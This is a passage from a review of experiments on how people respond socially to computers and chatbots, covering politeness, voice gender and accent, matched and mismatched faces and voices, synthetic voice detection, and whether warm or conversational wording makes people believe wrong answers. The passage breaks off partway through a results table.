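People still seem to respond differently to computers and humans when the interaction is spoken. In *Social reactions toward people vs. computers* (Aharoni and Fridlund, 2007), participants had a spoken interview for a competitive mock job with an interviewer labelled as either human or computer. Their impressions of the interviewer and their reported emotions were the same under both labels, but they responded to the interviewer differently. A questionnaire alone would not have shown this difference, and the ratings in the politeness experiment could be misleading for the same reason.

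In most of these experiments, people were social with the supposed computer but more so with the supposed person. Johnson and Gardner also describe an experiment in which people who were confident about a task did better when they believed a person was monitoring them, and worse when they believed a computer was. These findings fit a modest version of the media equation, in which people bring some of their social habits to machines, but contradict the claim that they treat people and machines alike.

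The gap also persists with language models, though not on every measure. In the 155 conversations analysed in *The Illusion of Empathy*, people rated chatbots as better conversational partners than humans but less empathetic. Because the partners really were different, the ratings reflect what the chatbots wrote as well as what people believed about them.

Researchers who borrow a measure from human psychology also have to check that it makes sense for a machine. *One size fits all?* (Nientimp, Müller and colleagues, including Heyselaar, 2026) used a task that measures everyday consideration. You choose one of three pens, two blue and one black, knowing that someone else will choose after you. Taking a blue pen is considerate because it leaves the other person a choice. In earlier experiments, people had shown no such consideration for robots, but the items on offer were things like mugs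 and pens. Students rated the usefulness of these items at an average of 5.8 out of 10 for a human and 1.3 for a robot. A person who doesn't leave the black pen for a robot may think that robots don't need pens.

The researchers therefore picked items that students considered about equally useful to humans and robots, such as routers and USB keys, and ran the task online with 200 people. The considerate choices no longer differed significantly between human and robot partners. Describing the partner's feelings and intentions made people more considerate towards a human but had almost no effect on how they treated a robot.

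The experiment does not establish that people now treat robots like humans, because part of the apparent consideration could reflect the odds of picking at random. The researchers inferred consideration by comparing choices from three items, two of them the same colour, with choices from four items, two of each colour. Someone picking at random would take one of the matching pair two-thirds of the time from the set of three, but would take a given colour only half the time from the set of four. The experiment also had no condition in which nobody chose after the participant.

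### Four explanations

Heyselaar's own explanation is that people respond socially to a device while it is new and stop once they are used to it. Even people who used computers daily in the early 1990s mostly wrote documents and e-mail, so a program that seemed to tutor and judge them would have been a surprise. Heyselaar supports this explanation by noting that social responses appeared with a talking car navigation system in 2005 and a lost robot asking for help in 2016, but not with a text chatbot in 2003 or robots in 2021. If novelty is the cause, today's chatbots and robots could lose their social effect within a generation.

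However, Heyselaar decided which devices counted as new after the results were known. According to its title, the 2003 study deals with web and telephone surveys. Heyselaar's list of successes includes a 2018 study of politeness to smartphones, which were hardly new. By 2019, 81% of American adults had one.

Whether "new" means new to society or new to the user also matters. Johnson and Gardner found social responses only in experienced users, as did an earlier experiment on flattery by the same group. They suggest that experienced users pay less attention and so respond more mindlessly. If personal familiarity made the effect fade, one would expect the opposite result, but the evidence on both sides is thin.

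*Is the Media Equation a Flash in the Pan?* (Pfeifer and Bickmore, 2011) reports a longer experiment, which followed the same 25 people for 40 days as a device became familiar. They reported their exercise every day, either through text or to a human-like character. People were more likely to start a session when they had exercised more, as someone might avoid a trainer after a lazy week. This tendency grew over time with the character and shrank with text. Novelty can explain the decline with text, but not the growth with the character. The human-like character also led people to report their exercise more accurately.

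Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, suggest that through years of practice with phones, voice assistants and chatbots, people may have developed separate scripts for these devices, which they follow just as mindlessly as their scripts for dealing with people. In the 1990s, a user who met a talking program had only the scripts for people. Someone who now gives a smart speaker a command without "please" may be following a habit learned for such devices, without stopping to think that it is a machine.

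This explains why responses to machines can be regular and automatic without matching responses to people. It also fits Heyselaar's result, since students in 2022 had long experience of computers that ask for ratings. But a researcher who finds that people treat a machine unlike a person can always say afterwards that they were following a machine script, so researchers can test the idea only if they describe the script first. Gambino and colleagues accept that this work has hardly begun, and recommend open-ended methods and studies over time. They also point out that people could carry habits learned with computers into how they treat each other.

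One recent experiment found that even experienced users can wrongly assume a chatbot knows what they know, a mistake people also make with human listeners. Petrasch and Jucks (2026), in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, showed 327 German-speaking students recordings of conversations with ChatGPT's voice mode. In one, a chatbot tells a student called Hannah that the cafeteria is still open. She finds it shut and replies in a neutral tone, "Thanks for sending me to the cafeteria." The chatbot has no way of knowing that it was shut. Yet participants who knew that the advice in such scenes had been bad said in 36% of cases that the chatbot would take the remark as sarcastic, compared with 1% when the advice had been good.

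Experience with chatbots made no significant difference to this error. About two thirds of the students had a lot of experience with chatbots, but far fewer had much experience with the voice mode. Petrasch and Jucks had no group that judged a human listener, so they can't say whether the error is as common with machines as with people. They also take the result as a sign that people treat chatbots socially, but this is less certain, because someone who forgets that others lack their knowledge might make the same mistake about a search engine. Still, the error could easily mislead a user, who may believe the device has understood a complaint when it has treated the words as thanks.

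Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, emphasize the cues a device gives. They propose that any one primary cue is enough to make a device seem like a social being. Primary cues are a human-sounding voice, a face, eye gaze, gestures, and a human or animal shape. Secondary cues, which include wording, movement, size and a machine-sounding voice, may contribute but are not enough alone. More cues, and more human ones, should produce stronger and less deliberate responses. People can still treat a device with few cues socially, but they do so knowingly, as when a driver names a car.

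On this view, Heyselaar's participants were not polite to the computer because text on a screen is only a secondary cue. Pfeifer and Bickmore's result also fits, since the social response lasted with the character but faded with text. But the 1990s computer displayed the same kind of text, so differences in cues cannot explain why it produced politeness and Heyselaar's did not. To explain the results by cues, one must either suppose that the original result was wrong or add that the same cue can lose its effect. Leichtmann and Nitsch's result is also hard to explain this way, because their robot should have had more than enough cues.

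Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007) proposed a theory of anthropomorphism in which people attribute human traits to a thing when knowledge about humans comes to mind more readily than knowledge about the thing itself, when they need to explain or predict what it will do, and when they want company. A smart speaker should therefore seem more human if it behaves erratically or if its owner is lonely. Users should need the human comparison less as they learn how the speaker works.

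Göbel, Betke and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Chatbot Familiarity and Frequency of Use on Human-Likeness*, surveyed 357 people and concluded that past experience helps shape how human a chatbot seems, in line with the theory. Because they surveyed people at only one moment, they could not show whether experience changes the impression or the impression encourages use. In a separate study by Nientimp and colleagues, 32 people kept a small robot called Cozmo at home for three days, and their ratings of its human-likeness rose. One would expect the ratings to fall if learning about a device always replaces human comparisons, but three days is a short time, and much of what people learned about Cozmo was human-like, since it displays emotions and recognises faces.

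Cozmo's owners were no more considerate towards it at the end of the study than at the beginning. Epley and colleagues' theory concerns what people attribute to a thing, and this study suggests that those attributions do not necessarily change how people behave towards it. However, the task used the original items, such as pens, so the owners may have seen no reason to save one for Cozmo.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

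Most of these studies changed the device, the cues and the users' experience together. To separate the explanations, a researcher could have people learn from a tutor on either a smart speaker they use every day or a plain box they have never seen. Each device would speak the same words in either a human-sounding or a machine-sounding voice. Afterwards, half the people would rate the tutor when the device itself asks them, and half would rate it on paper after hearing that nobody will enter their answers into any device. The politeness gap is the difference between the two groups' ratings.

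| Explanation | Where the politeness gap should be largest |
|---|---|
| Novelty | On the unfamiliar box, with either voice |
| Learned scripts | On the unfamiliar box, unless it reminds people of a device they know |
| Quality of cues | With the human-sounding voice, on both devices |
| Three-factor theory | Among people who want company or cannot predict the device |

Novelty and learned scripts lead to similar predictions here, so the experiment needs one more condition. Some people could wake the unfamiliar box by saying a name and then a command, as they do with their own speaker, so that a new device would prompt an old habit. If politeness disappeared at once, learned scripts would be the better explanation, and if it remained, novelty would be. The researcher could test the three-factor theory by asking about loneliness beforehand and making some of the devices respond unpredictably.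 Another group, told that a human teacher was speaking through the device, would show how large the gap is between politeness to a device and politeness to a person.

Such an experiment would have to be large. If the gap were half a standard deviation on the unfamiliar box and zero on the familiar speaker, the basic eight-group design would need about 64 people per group, or 512 in all, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. If the gap on the box were only a quarter of a standard deviation, it would need around 2,000.

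It should also measure whether people follow good and bad advice, not just how polite they are. Neither Heyselaar nor Gerritsen and colleagues recorded this, and Johnson and Gardner's computer generated its suggestions by altering each person's own answers, so following them was neither right nor wrong. If the tutor also answered factual questions, some of them incorrectly, the researcher could count how often people followed its right and wrong answers. If people accept wrong answers from a human-sounding device because it is new to them, over-reliance should fall as they get used to it. If they accept them because the voice is convincing, long use alone will not reduce over-reliance.

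## Experiments on voice: speech against text, voice gender, and mismatched voices

Users form a fuller impression of a device when it speaks its reply than when it prints the same words on a screen. From a few seconds of speech, people guess the speaker's sex, age and weight, where they grew up, how dominant or outgoing they are, and what mood they are in. They also use pace and stress to judge whether the speaker is paying attention, because people adjust both to what the other person has just said. People make the same guesses about a synthetic voice, although there is no person behind it with an age or a mood.

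Listeners find it hard to set these impressions aside. Gong and Nass (2007), in *When a Talking-Face Computer Agent is Half-Human and Half-Humanoid*, describe an experiment in which people judged whether a speaker was male or female. They took longer when a male voice said "girl" or a female voice said "man", so the word interfered with their judgement even though it was irrelevant to the task. People also have good reason to assume that a voice has a speaker, since until recently any voice that answered questions in new sentences belonged to a person. A voice assistant has no visible body to contradict this assumption, which Abercrombie and colleagues suggest makes it easier for users to imagine a person.

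### The same words, spoken and written

In 2016 two psychologists published four experiments on whether a voice makes words seem to come from a human mind. They presented the same words as text or as speech and asked people whether a human or a computer had created them. People who heard the words were more likely to credit a human than people who read them, whether a person or a computer had written them. A subtitled video of someone performing the computer's script didn't have this effect, and neither did speech without natural changes of pace and intonation, so lively delivery seems to matter more than sound itself.

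In these experiments, the voice gave people a false belief about words whose origin they didn't know. Someone who has bought a smart speaker knows where its words come from, so for that user it matters more whether the voice makes the answers more believable.

Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) tested this with 2,165 American adults in *Believing Anthropomorphism*. Each person clicked through 20 ready-made questions about health, medications, careers, travel and cooking, and saw what looked like a language model's answers. Half only read the text, and half also heard a synthetic female voice from Google read it out. Independently of the voice, the answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". The answers were otherwise identical.

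People who heard the voice rated the system as more human-like, but only by about 0.17 standard deviations, judging from the reported statistics. They also rated the answers as more accurate on average, and the voice raised these ratings more for answers about health than for those about medications and careers. The voice had no significant effect on how trustworthy they found the system overall, how risky they thought a wrong answer would be, or whether they said they would check the answers elsewhere.

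People who heard the voice thought the answers more accurate on average but the system no more trustworthy. This may be because each person rated accuracy 20 times but trustworthiness only once, on a five-point scale, so a small difference in perceived accuracy was easier to detect. People who found the system more human-like did rate it as more trustworthy, and Cohn and colleagues report this as a strong relationship. But one of the five items in their human-likeness scale was competence, and someone who thinks a system is competent will usually trust it more, whether or not it seems human.

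The word "I" did not make the system seem more human-like. It did make answers about medications seem more accurate and less risky, which is worrying because a wrong answer about a medicine can do serious harm. It had the opposite effect on answers about careers, and nobody has a good explanation why. Some of these differences could be due to chance, since there were five topics and several ratings.

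The study doesn't show whether the voice led anyone to a bad decision. Nobody had to act on an answer, and Cohn and colleagues did not compare ratings of right and wrong answers. People in the speech group both saw and heard every answer, so they may simply have taken in more of it.

Younger adults may respond less to such systems. Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, tested the same two cues on 1,530 people from four generations. The youngest, aged 18 to 26, consistently anthropomorphised the system less. This fits the learned-scripts explanation better than the evolutionary one. But the study compared different age groups at one time, so the youngest group may change as it gets older.

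Advertising researchers disagree about whether speech persuades better than text. *Is voice really persuasive?* reports a preregistered experiment with 450 people, for which the researchers recorded their predictions and analysis plan in advance. They expected a voice assistant to seem more human-like than a text one but found the reverse. In *How Social Cues in Virtual Assistants Influence Concerns and Persuasion*, Voorveld and Araujo asked 180 people to imagine receiving a recommendation from an assistant. Those who heard it from a smart speaker worried most about security, and the recommendation was most persuasive as text on a screen. Giving the assistant a human name made people less concerned about their autonomy.

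Voice quality could explain some of the conflict. *Examining the persuasiveness of text and voice agents* (2025) reports an experiment in which 212 people talked to an assistant that recommended a camera. In one version, the synthetic voice stressed words as a human speaker would, depending on what the user already knew and what was new. People liked the brand more after hearing this voice than after reading the text, apparently because the assistant seemed more human-like and its advice more personal.

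This result agrees with the 2016 experiments, in which speech lost its advantage without natural intonation. A flat or badly stressed voice is an immediate sign of a machine, while text contains few clues about who wrote it. An assistant with a poor voice can therefore seem less human than one that uses only text. Speech synthesis has improved greatly since the earlier of these studies, so their unfavourable results for voice may not apply to current devices.

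A better opinion of a camera brand mainly benefits its seller. The buyer benefits only if the camera suits them, and well-placed vocal stress doesn't make that more likely. Such stress could still help users by making the important part of a long spoken answer easier to find.

### Voice gender

People soon assign a gender to any voice they hear, and most voice assistants have sounded female. *Gender Ambiguity in Voice Based Assistants* (Mooshammer and Etzrodt, 2022) cites a count in which around 70% of assistants offered only a female voice. Critics fear that this teaches people to associate women with taking orders. A more immediate problem for users is that the voice may affect how much they believe an answer.

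Evidence that people apply gender stereotypes to computer voices goes back to a 1997 paper by Nass, Moon and Green, *Are Machines Gender Neutral?*, which reported an experiment with 40 people. A computer with a recorded male or female voice taught each person facts about "love and relationships" and about "computers and technology". A second computer, also with a male or female voice, then praised the tutor's performance. The voices were the only suggestion of gender. The experiment tested for three stereotypes and found all three. For example, people rated a female-voiced tutor as better informed about love and worse informed about technology than a male-voiced tutor that had taught the same facts. They also took the praise more seriously when it came in a male voice.

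The experiment is weak because it had so few participants, as did the politeness study that Heyselaar failed to replicate. Jones and Zellou therefore ran an updated version in 2024 with 85 students in California, reported in *Voice accentedness, but not gender, affects social responses to a computer tutor*. They couldn't replicate the experiment directly because the 1997 article did not list all the facts it used, and some of those it did list were out of date, such as the claim that a computer runs more slowly the more wire it has. They wrote new facts about the same two subjects and presented them through a "TutorBot" with synthetic voices from Amazon. Each student heard a female voice teach one subject and a male voice teach the other, with the text on screen.

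The gender of the voice had no significant effect on how competent, knowledgeable, likeable or helpful the tutor seemed, or on how well students recognised the facts afterwards. Students thought the tutor more competent on love than on technology, whichever voice they heard. These results are only weak evidence against the stereotype, because with 85 students Jones and Zellou could easily have missed a moderate effect. If the stereotype held, a female voice would gain more from the subject of love than a male one, and the competence ratings leaned that way, though not significantly (*p* = 0.11).

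*The Sound of Persuasion* describes a far larger test, in which 4,300 people spoke by telephone with AI agents that tried to change their minds about a political topic. The agents followed the same instructions, and the researchers randomly gave them a male or female voice. Overall, neither voice was more persuasive. An experiment of this size would probably have detected a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation, so any general advantage for male voices must be very small in such calls. Male voices could still do better with some listeners or topics, and female voices with others.

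Other experiments do find that voice gender matters, though the effects don't all favour male voices. Jones and Zellou cite one from 2020 in which people found a female-voiced assistant more likeable but less competent than a male-voiced one. In a study that the psychologist Chris Mayhorn described to National Geographic, people trusted a female voice more for advice about medication and thought female voices were more benevolent. A person who follows advice from one voice but rejects the same advice from the other is making a mistake in one of the two cases, depending on whether the advice is good.

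A designer might try to avoid the problem with a voice that sounds neither male nor female. Gaskell's *Should Chatbots Have A Gender (And What Happens When They Do)?* reports an experiment in which assistants with feminine, masculine or neutral voices were set up to make mistakes, then apologise or offer compensation. The researchers found clear stereotypes in how people judged the assistants and behaved towards them. They hoped that an ambiguous voice might reduce such biases, but the experiment was small.

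It is also unclear what counts as a neutral voice. Mooshammer and Etzrodt mention research in which some people described a female-sounding assistant as neutral or something else, rather than female. Users may be developing a separate category for these devices. If so, changing the voice's pitch could matter less than critics and designers suppose.

### Accent

Jones and Zellou found a clearer effect of accent. Half their students had tutors that spoke American English with a native accent, and the other half had tutors with a Castilian Spanish accent. Students rated the Spanish-accented tutors as less competent, less knowledgeable and less helpful, but the students taught by those tutors were not significantly worse at recognising what they had been taught.

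Here a human-like cue misled users into distrusting and undervaluing a tutor that had taught them about as well as the other. Someone who did this outside the laboratory might ignore good advice. Studies of human teachers have found a similar bias. Jones and Zellou cite work in which American students rated lecturers lower or misunderstood them when they believed the lecturers were foreign, even when the speech they heard came from a native speaker.

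The accent effect can depend on how well the device performs. Cohn and colleagues cite an experiment in which people invested money through an automated partner. They invested more when it had a standard southern British accent than when it had a Liverpool or Birmingham accent, but only if it was paying good returns. It is reassuring that a prestigious accent did not make up for poor returns, but investors see their returns quickly, while someone who asks a device a medical question may never find out whether the answer was right.

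Most companies give their devices the local standard accent. Abercrombie and colleagues object that this reinforces ideas about whose speech is acceptable. They also see a risk in copying each user's accent, because people tend to trust those who sound like members of their own group. Such a device would not lose trust by sounding like an outsider, but it might gain trust it had not earned.

### Faces and voices that do not match

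People perceive a face and a voice together. In the McGurk effect, for example, someone who watches lips form "ga" while hearing "ba" perceives "da". A company designing a talking character can choose its face and voice separately, and may pair the best available example of each without checking whether they match.

Gong and Nass tested such pairings with two groups of 80 students. They combined one of two faces, a male actor's or an obviously computer-generated one called Baldi, with one of two voices, the actor's or an obviously synthetic one made by a speech program called Festival. For the human face with the synthetic voice, the actor learned to mouth the words in time with the recording.

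In one study, students typed answers to the talking face's questions about intimate matters, such as what they felt most guilty about. In the other, the face read out five book reviews of up to 193 words, which students could hear only once. The table gives averages across men and women. Judging time is the number of seconds students spent on each questionnaire item about the character.

| Face and voice | Trust in the interviewer (out of 7) | Words per intimate answer | Judging time, interview study | Self-rated understanding of book reviews (out of 10) |
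|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human face, human voice | 4.96 | 17.7 | 4.2 | 8.0 |
| Human face, synthetic voice | 4.35 | 11.2 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Synthetic face, human voice | 4.30 | 9.0 | 5.1 | 7.6 |
| Synthetic face, synthetic voice | 4.96 | 11.3 | 4.2 | 5.1 |

Students trusted the matched characters more and judged them faster. They trusted the entirely synthetic interviewer as much as the entirely human one, but trusted it less when a real human voice replaced its synthetic one. A more human cue is therefore not always an improvement, even for a designer who only wants people to trust the product.

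The pattern is less clear for how much students disclosed. They disclosed the most to the interviewer with a human face and a human voice, but wrote about as much for the entirely synthetic interviewer as for the human face with the synthetic voice. Gong and Nass count this as support for matching, and the statistical test supports their reading. It is also hard to call the extra disclosure a benefit to the students, who gained nothing from telling an interviewing system more about their guilt.

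Matching the voice to the face stopped mattering when the speech was hard to follow. Students felt they understood the book reviews much better in the human voice, whichever face delivered them, and they also liked the reviews and the books more. Gong and Nass did not test the students' actual comprehension, but long passages in the synthetic speech of the time were known to be difficult. A voice that users cannot follow does not help them, even if it is clearly a machine's.

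Nass argued throughout the 1990s that people respond to computers as they do to people, but he and Gong conclude here that people put humans and human-like machines in separate categories. They note that the earlier research had mostly compared one computer with another. Their own two studies used only one actor and one artificial face, so a peculiarity of either could have affected the results.

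A more recent experiment found no disadvantage when a device's voice did not match its body. For *Talking body*, Haresamudram, Torre and colleagues (2024) recruited 800 people online and got usable answers from 785. Each person watched a three-minute video in which a travel assistant called Otto helped a woman plan a holiday. Otto was either a plain speaker or a humanoid robot with glowing eyes and mouth, and had one of four voices: a real man's, the same man's voice distorted to sound robotic, an AI-generated voice from NaturalReader, or the older built-in voice of an Apple computer.

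The voice strongly affected how human-like Otto seemed, and the effect was equal for the robot and the speaker. A human voice suited both equally well, perhaps because people have no firm expectation of how a robot should sound, whereas they do have one for a man. To the researchers' surprise, Otto seemed slightly more human-like as a speaker than as a robot. A speaker shows almost nothing that could contradict the voice.

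After Haresamudram and colleagues left out the distorted voice, neither Otto's body nor its voice significantly changed how much people trusted it. They used questions designed to measure trust in people (is it benevolent?) and trust in technology (is it reliable?), and got similar answers. People had just watched Otto complete its task without a mistake, and their typical trust score was 5 or 6 out of 7. A device's voice may have little effect on trust when people have seen the device do its job. The experiment did not test how the voices would compare if Otto made a mistake, such as booking the wrong hotel.

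This partly explains why Cohn and colleagues found that a voice made answers seem more accurate, while Haresamudram and colleagues found no effect on trust. Cohn's participants usually had no way to tell whether an answer was right, so they had more reason to rely on other cues. The studies also made different comparisons, since Cohn's added a voice to text and Haresamudram's replaced one voice with another.

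### Unease at nearly human voices

Many designers worry about the "uncanny valley", the idea that people like a machine more as it becomes more human-like, until it is nearly human and suddenly seems eerie. The idea was originally about how robots look. If it also holds for voices, the very good synthetic voices of recent years should bother people more than the crude ones they replaced.

Gong and Nass's results offer some support. The women in both studies found the mismatched characters stranger and more disturbing than the matched ones. In the book study, they rated the human face with the synthetic voice 7.2 on a ten-point scale of negative feelings, and the entirely human character 2.9. Men showed no such difference, and each group had only ten women. The unease also came from combining a face with a voice, and most talking devices have no face.

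*Talking body* is a better test of voice alone, and it found no uncanny valley. In a separate test, 216 people had rated the AI-generated voice as more lifelike than the old Apple voice but less lifelike than the real man's, which is where an uncanny valley would predict a dip in liking. People liked the AI-generated voice as much as the man's and more than the Apple voice, and they reported feeling safer with it than with the Apple voice.

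The distorted human voice was the one people disliked, and 32 of them volunteered complaints that it was unclear, weird or unpleasant. They also rated it the least lifelike of the four, so they can't have found it disturbing for being almost human. Poor sound is a simpler explanation. A test of one AI voice in one short video can't rule out the uncanny valley, and a voice might become eerie in other ways, such as by staying cheerful while the user describes a bereavement.

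### Telling synthetic voices from human ones

All the students in Gong and Nass's interview study correctly identified the synthetic voices. By 2024 the difference was smaller but still audible. In a separate test by Haresamudram and colleagues, 216 people heard 15 seconds of each voice and rated how lifelike it was. When each person's ratings are converted to ranks from 1 (least lifelike) to 4 (most lifelike), the real voice averaged 3.72 and the synthetic NaturalReader voice 3.03. These listeners knew they were judging artificiality and heard the voices one after another, which makes the task easier than it would be on the telephone.

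Newer systems are harder to detect. In 2025 Nadine Lavan, a psychologist at Queen Mary University of London, and colleagues published an experiment on voices made with ElevenLabs, a commercial speech generator. Some were clones, which copy a particular person from recordings, and others were invented. Listeners judged 58% of the clones and 62% of the real voices to be human, so they were close to guessing when telling the two apart. They did better with the invented voices, judging 41% of them to be human.

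Whether a listener can tell a synthetic voice from a human one depends on the system and on whether it copies a real person. These experiments used short recordings, but a conversation offers other clues, such as odd pauses or an answer that misses the point. Full-duplex systems such as GPT‑Live are removing some of those clues. A caller who cannot hear the difference has to rely on the operator to disclose that the voice is a machine.

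### Should a machine sound like a machine?

In 2017, Wilson and Moore contrasted the voices of robots, aliens and cartoon characters in fiction with those of real talking devices. According to Abercrombie and colleagues, they found that sound designers had altered the fictional voices with creaks, breathiness or echoes to suit each character. Real devices "invariably sound humanlike", and Wilson and Moore warned that this could mislead users about what the technology can do. On this argument, a device's voice should suggest its real abilities, so a device that understands only a few commands should not sound able to discuss them.

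The argument depends on the claims that users expect too much of talking devices and that a human-like voice is part of the reason. There is good evidence for the first claim. In scenes like the one about the closed cafeteria, Petrasch and Jucks's participants often expected ChatGPT's voice mode to recognise sarcasm that it had no way of detecting. But all the participants heard the same kind of voice, so the mistake might have been just as common with a robotic voice or with text.

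The second claim has mixed support. Accent changed how competent the tutor in Jones and Zellou's study seemed, and adding a voice made the answers in Cohn and colleagues' study seem more accurate, so voices can clearly affect judgements of ability. But the people who watched Otto thought it equally intelligent with the real human voice, the AI-generated one and the old Apple one. They had already seen it succeed. Wilson and Moore are concerned with what people expect before they have seen a device succeed or fail, and *Talking body* did not measure those expectations.

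Making a voice less human also has drawbacks. The distorted voice in *Talking body* sounded much like a robot in a film, and people disliked it and felt less safe with it. Gong and Nass's students struggled to follow long passages in an artificial voice. These are problems with particular voices, and it should now be possible to make one that is clear but still obviously a machine's. Gong and Nass's interview study suggests that such a voice need not reduce users' trust, at least when the rest of the device looks artificial too.

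The case for a robotic voice was easier to make in 2017, when most devices recognised a limited set of commands and a fluent human voice led users to expect far more than the devices could do. A device that runs on a current language model can discuss almost anything, but it has specific weaknesses, such as not knowing that the cafeteria was shut. These are harder to convey through a voice, because a robotic tone would lower the user's expectations of everything, including the many things the device does well.

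Researchers could test Wilson and Moore's argument directly by playing people a few neutral sentences in a human-like or a machine-like voice, then asking which requests on a list the device would understand. Comparing the answers with what the device can do would show which voice leads to more accurate expectations. The list would need to include requests that the device handles well, because otherwise a voice that made people expect nothing would appear to be the most accurate.

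## Experiments on friendly and conversational wording, and belief in wrong answers

Some users say they would put up with mistakes in return for a friendlier manner. In *Personality over Precision*, Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2025) asked 173 people in the United States whether they would prefer ChatGPT to Google because it is human-like, "despite incorrect or misleading information". On average, people who used both every day agreed slightly (3.5 out of 5), while those who used only Google every day disagreed slightly (2.7).

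Someone who says this may still check what the device tells them. To learn whether the manner itself leads people to accept wrong answers, researchers have to vary the manner and measure what people believe or do. Most have used text chatbots because they can change the wording without also changing a voice.

### A trust game in six countries

In the largest of these experiments, people trusted a more human-like chatbot no more than a plain one. For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025), Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues recruited 2,400 people, 400 each from the United States, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil. Each person had a short conversation about everyday subjects, such as food, with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers told all the participants that the chatbot was a language model.

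The researchers varied the chatbot's appearance and timing independently of its warmth and sociability. For half the people, the chatbot had a human emoji and a local first name, such as Alex, used slang and emojis, and varied the speed and length of its replies. For the other half, it had a robot emoji and replied quickly in an even, neutral style. The sociable version expressed empathy, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style, while the other version kept to facts and the task.

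People rated the most human-like version 0.386 points higher for human-likeness, on a five-point scale, than the least human-like one. Appearance and timing alone added 0.204 points and sociability alone added 0.181, so the combined effect was about the sum of the two. The most human-like version also scored higher on most of the other traits, but people didn't find it more intelligent, competent or conscious. In an earlier study by the same team, 75% of people had already rated an ordinary chatbot as conscious. People also wrote more to the most human-like version (*d* = 0.25), but it wrote more too, which may have encouraged them.

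To measure trust by behaviour, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues used the trust game, which economists designed for experiments with pairs of people. Each person received 100 points, worth real money, and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled the points sent, and the chatbot then chose how many to give back. If a person sends *x* points and gets *y* back, they finish with:

final points = (100 − *x*) + *y*

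Someone who sends 60 points keeps 40, and the chatbot receives 180. The person finishes with 130 points if it gives back half, and 40 if it gives back nothing. Sending points leaves the person better off only if the chatbot returns more than a third of what it receives, so the number sent shows how much they will risk on the chatbot returning enough.

People sent almost the same number of points to the most human-like chatbot as to the least human-like one (*d* = 0.002). A non-significant difference can mean that an experiment was too small, so the researchers also ran an equivalence test. They set 0.20 standard deviations as the smallest difference worth caring about, and the data ruled out both an increase and a decrease that large. With about 600 people in each group, the true difference is probably within 0.11 standard deviations of zero.

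This is strong evidence about the points but weaker evidence about belief in wrong answers, because the game gave people no answers to accept or reject. The researchers had also told the players that the chatbot's goal was to maximise its own points. Anyone who took this literally should have sent nothing, since a chatbot with that goal has no reason to return any points. Plain information about a device's aims may influence people more than emojis and a friendly tone do. That would be reassuring, but users rarely get such information.

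Schimmelpfennig and colleagues argue that the effects of human-like design depend on culture. In Brazil, human-like design made people more eager to use the chatbot again and more likely to see it as a friend, and they reported trusting it more. In Japan, the version with human-like appearance and timing but without the warmth had the opposite effects.

The researchers describe these country results as exploratory, and the results are weak evidence for a claim about culture. With about 100 people per version in each country, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more. It also produced 108 estimates (six countries, three comparisons and six outcomes), of which about five would be statistically significant by chance. The differences in trust appeared in questionnaire answers but not in points sent. The Japanese participants did not find even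 the most human-like version significantly more human-like, so their reaction is hard to attribute to human-likeness.

The result for all six countries together is much firmer, though it applies to short text conversations about harmless subjects with a single model. Even the plain version ran on GPT-4o, which is sociable by default, so the contrast was milder than it could have been. All four researchers worked at Google, which makes chatbots. They wrote their analysis plan in advance but never formally registered it because of an upload problem.

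### False health claims and the machine heuristic

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar directly tested belief in false answers. They told 477 people they were helping to test a new AI health assistant. Each person picked one question from a list and received a false answer in either a highly conversational or a less conversational style. One false claim was that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*). People found the false information more credible when the style was highly conversational.

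Liao and Sundar explain this by the machine heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge a machine by what they assume machines in general are good and bad at. People assume that machines are accurate and unbiased, but also that they are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions. Someone worried about their health may therefore doubt that a machine has understood their case. Liao and Sundar found that the conversational style made people less likely to think of these weaknesses.

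If this explanation is right, a chatty manner can make people believe a device more without making them think it is cleverer, because it removes a reason for doubt. The positive side of the heuristic also complicates the case for making machines sound like machines, as Wilson and Moore, among others, have proposed. A cold, mechanical answer might make people think of a machine's weaknesses, but it might also remind them that machines are supposed to be accurate.

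The explanation isn't settled, however. In an earlier conference abstract on the same experiment, also called *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar attributed the higher trust to social presence. Both explanations could be true. People who have just found a chatbot pleasant may rate it highly on several scales, which would make it hard to tell which impression led to the belief.

The experiment also tested ways to make people check the answers. Some people saw no checking tool, and some saw a small icon warning that the information might be wrong. Others had a button that looked up whether evidence supported the answer. Clicking it was optional for some of this group, while the rest had to click it before they could continue. The icon alone did not lower trust, which fell only among people who clicked the button. Nearly half of those who had the choice clicked it.

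People who chose to click may have been more doubtful to begin with, so checking may not have caused their lower trust. The compulsory button avoids this problem because everyone in that group had to click. Neither tool is easy to adapt to speech. A smart speaker has nowhere to show an icon, and a spoken warning after every answer would soon become tiresome. The speaker could offer to check an answer, but the user would still have to accept.

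Every answer in this experiment was false, so it cannot show whether the conversational style would also have made true answers more credible. If it did, the style could help users of a device that is usually right. People also saw only one reply and didn't have to act on it, so someone who rated a claim about ginger as credible might still not give up chemotherapy because of it.

### Warm answers with the web at hand

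Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), the team behind the survey on ChatGPT and Google, ran an experiment reported in *The Decision to Verify*. They gave 199 people six multiple-choice questions and a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The chatbot's answer appeared automatically with each question, and three of the six answers were wrong. People could question the chatbot further, search the web or use any other source. A browser extension recorded which pages they opened.

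Half the people used a neutral chatbot and half used a warm one. To keep the content the same, the researchers produced the neutral answers and then had the warm chatbot rewrite them. Each warm answer opened with "Amazing question!", used emojis and emotional words, and ended with an offer to explore the subject further. People rated the warm chatbot 5.7 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral one 4.8, so they apparently didn't find the neutral one cold.

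The table gives the effect of warmth as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A ratio above 1 means warmth made the event more likely.

| What people did | Odds with the warm chatbot, relative to the neutral one | *p* |
|---|---|---|
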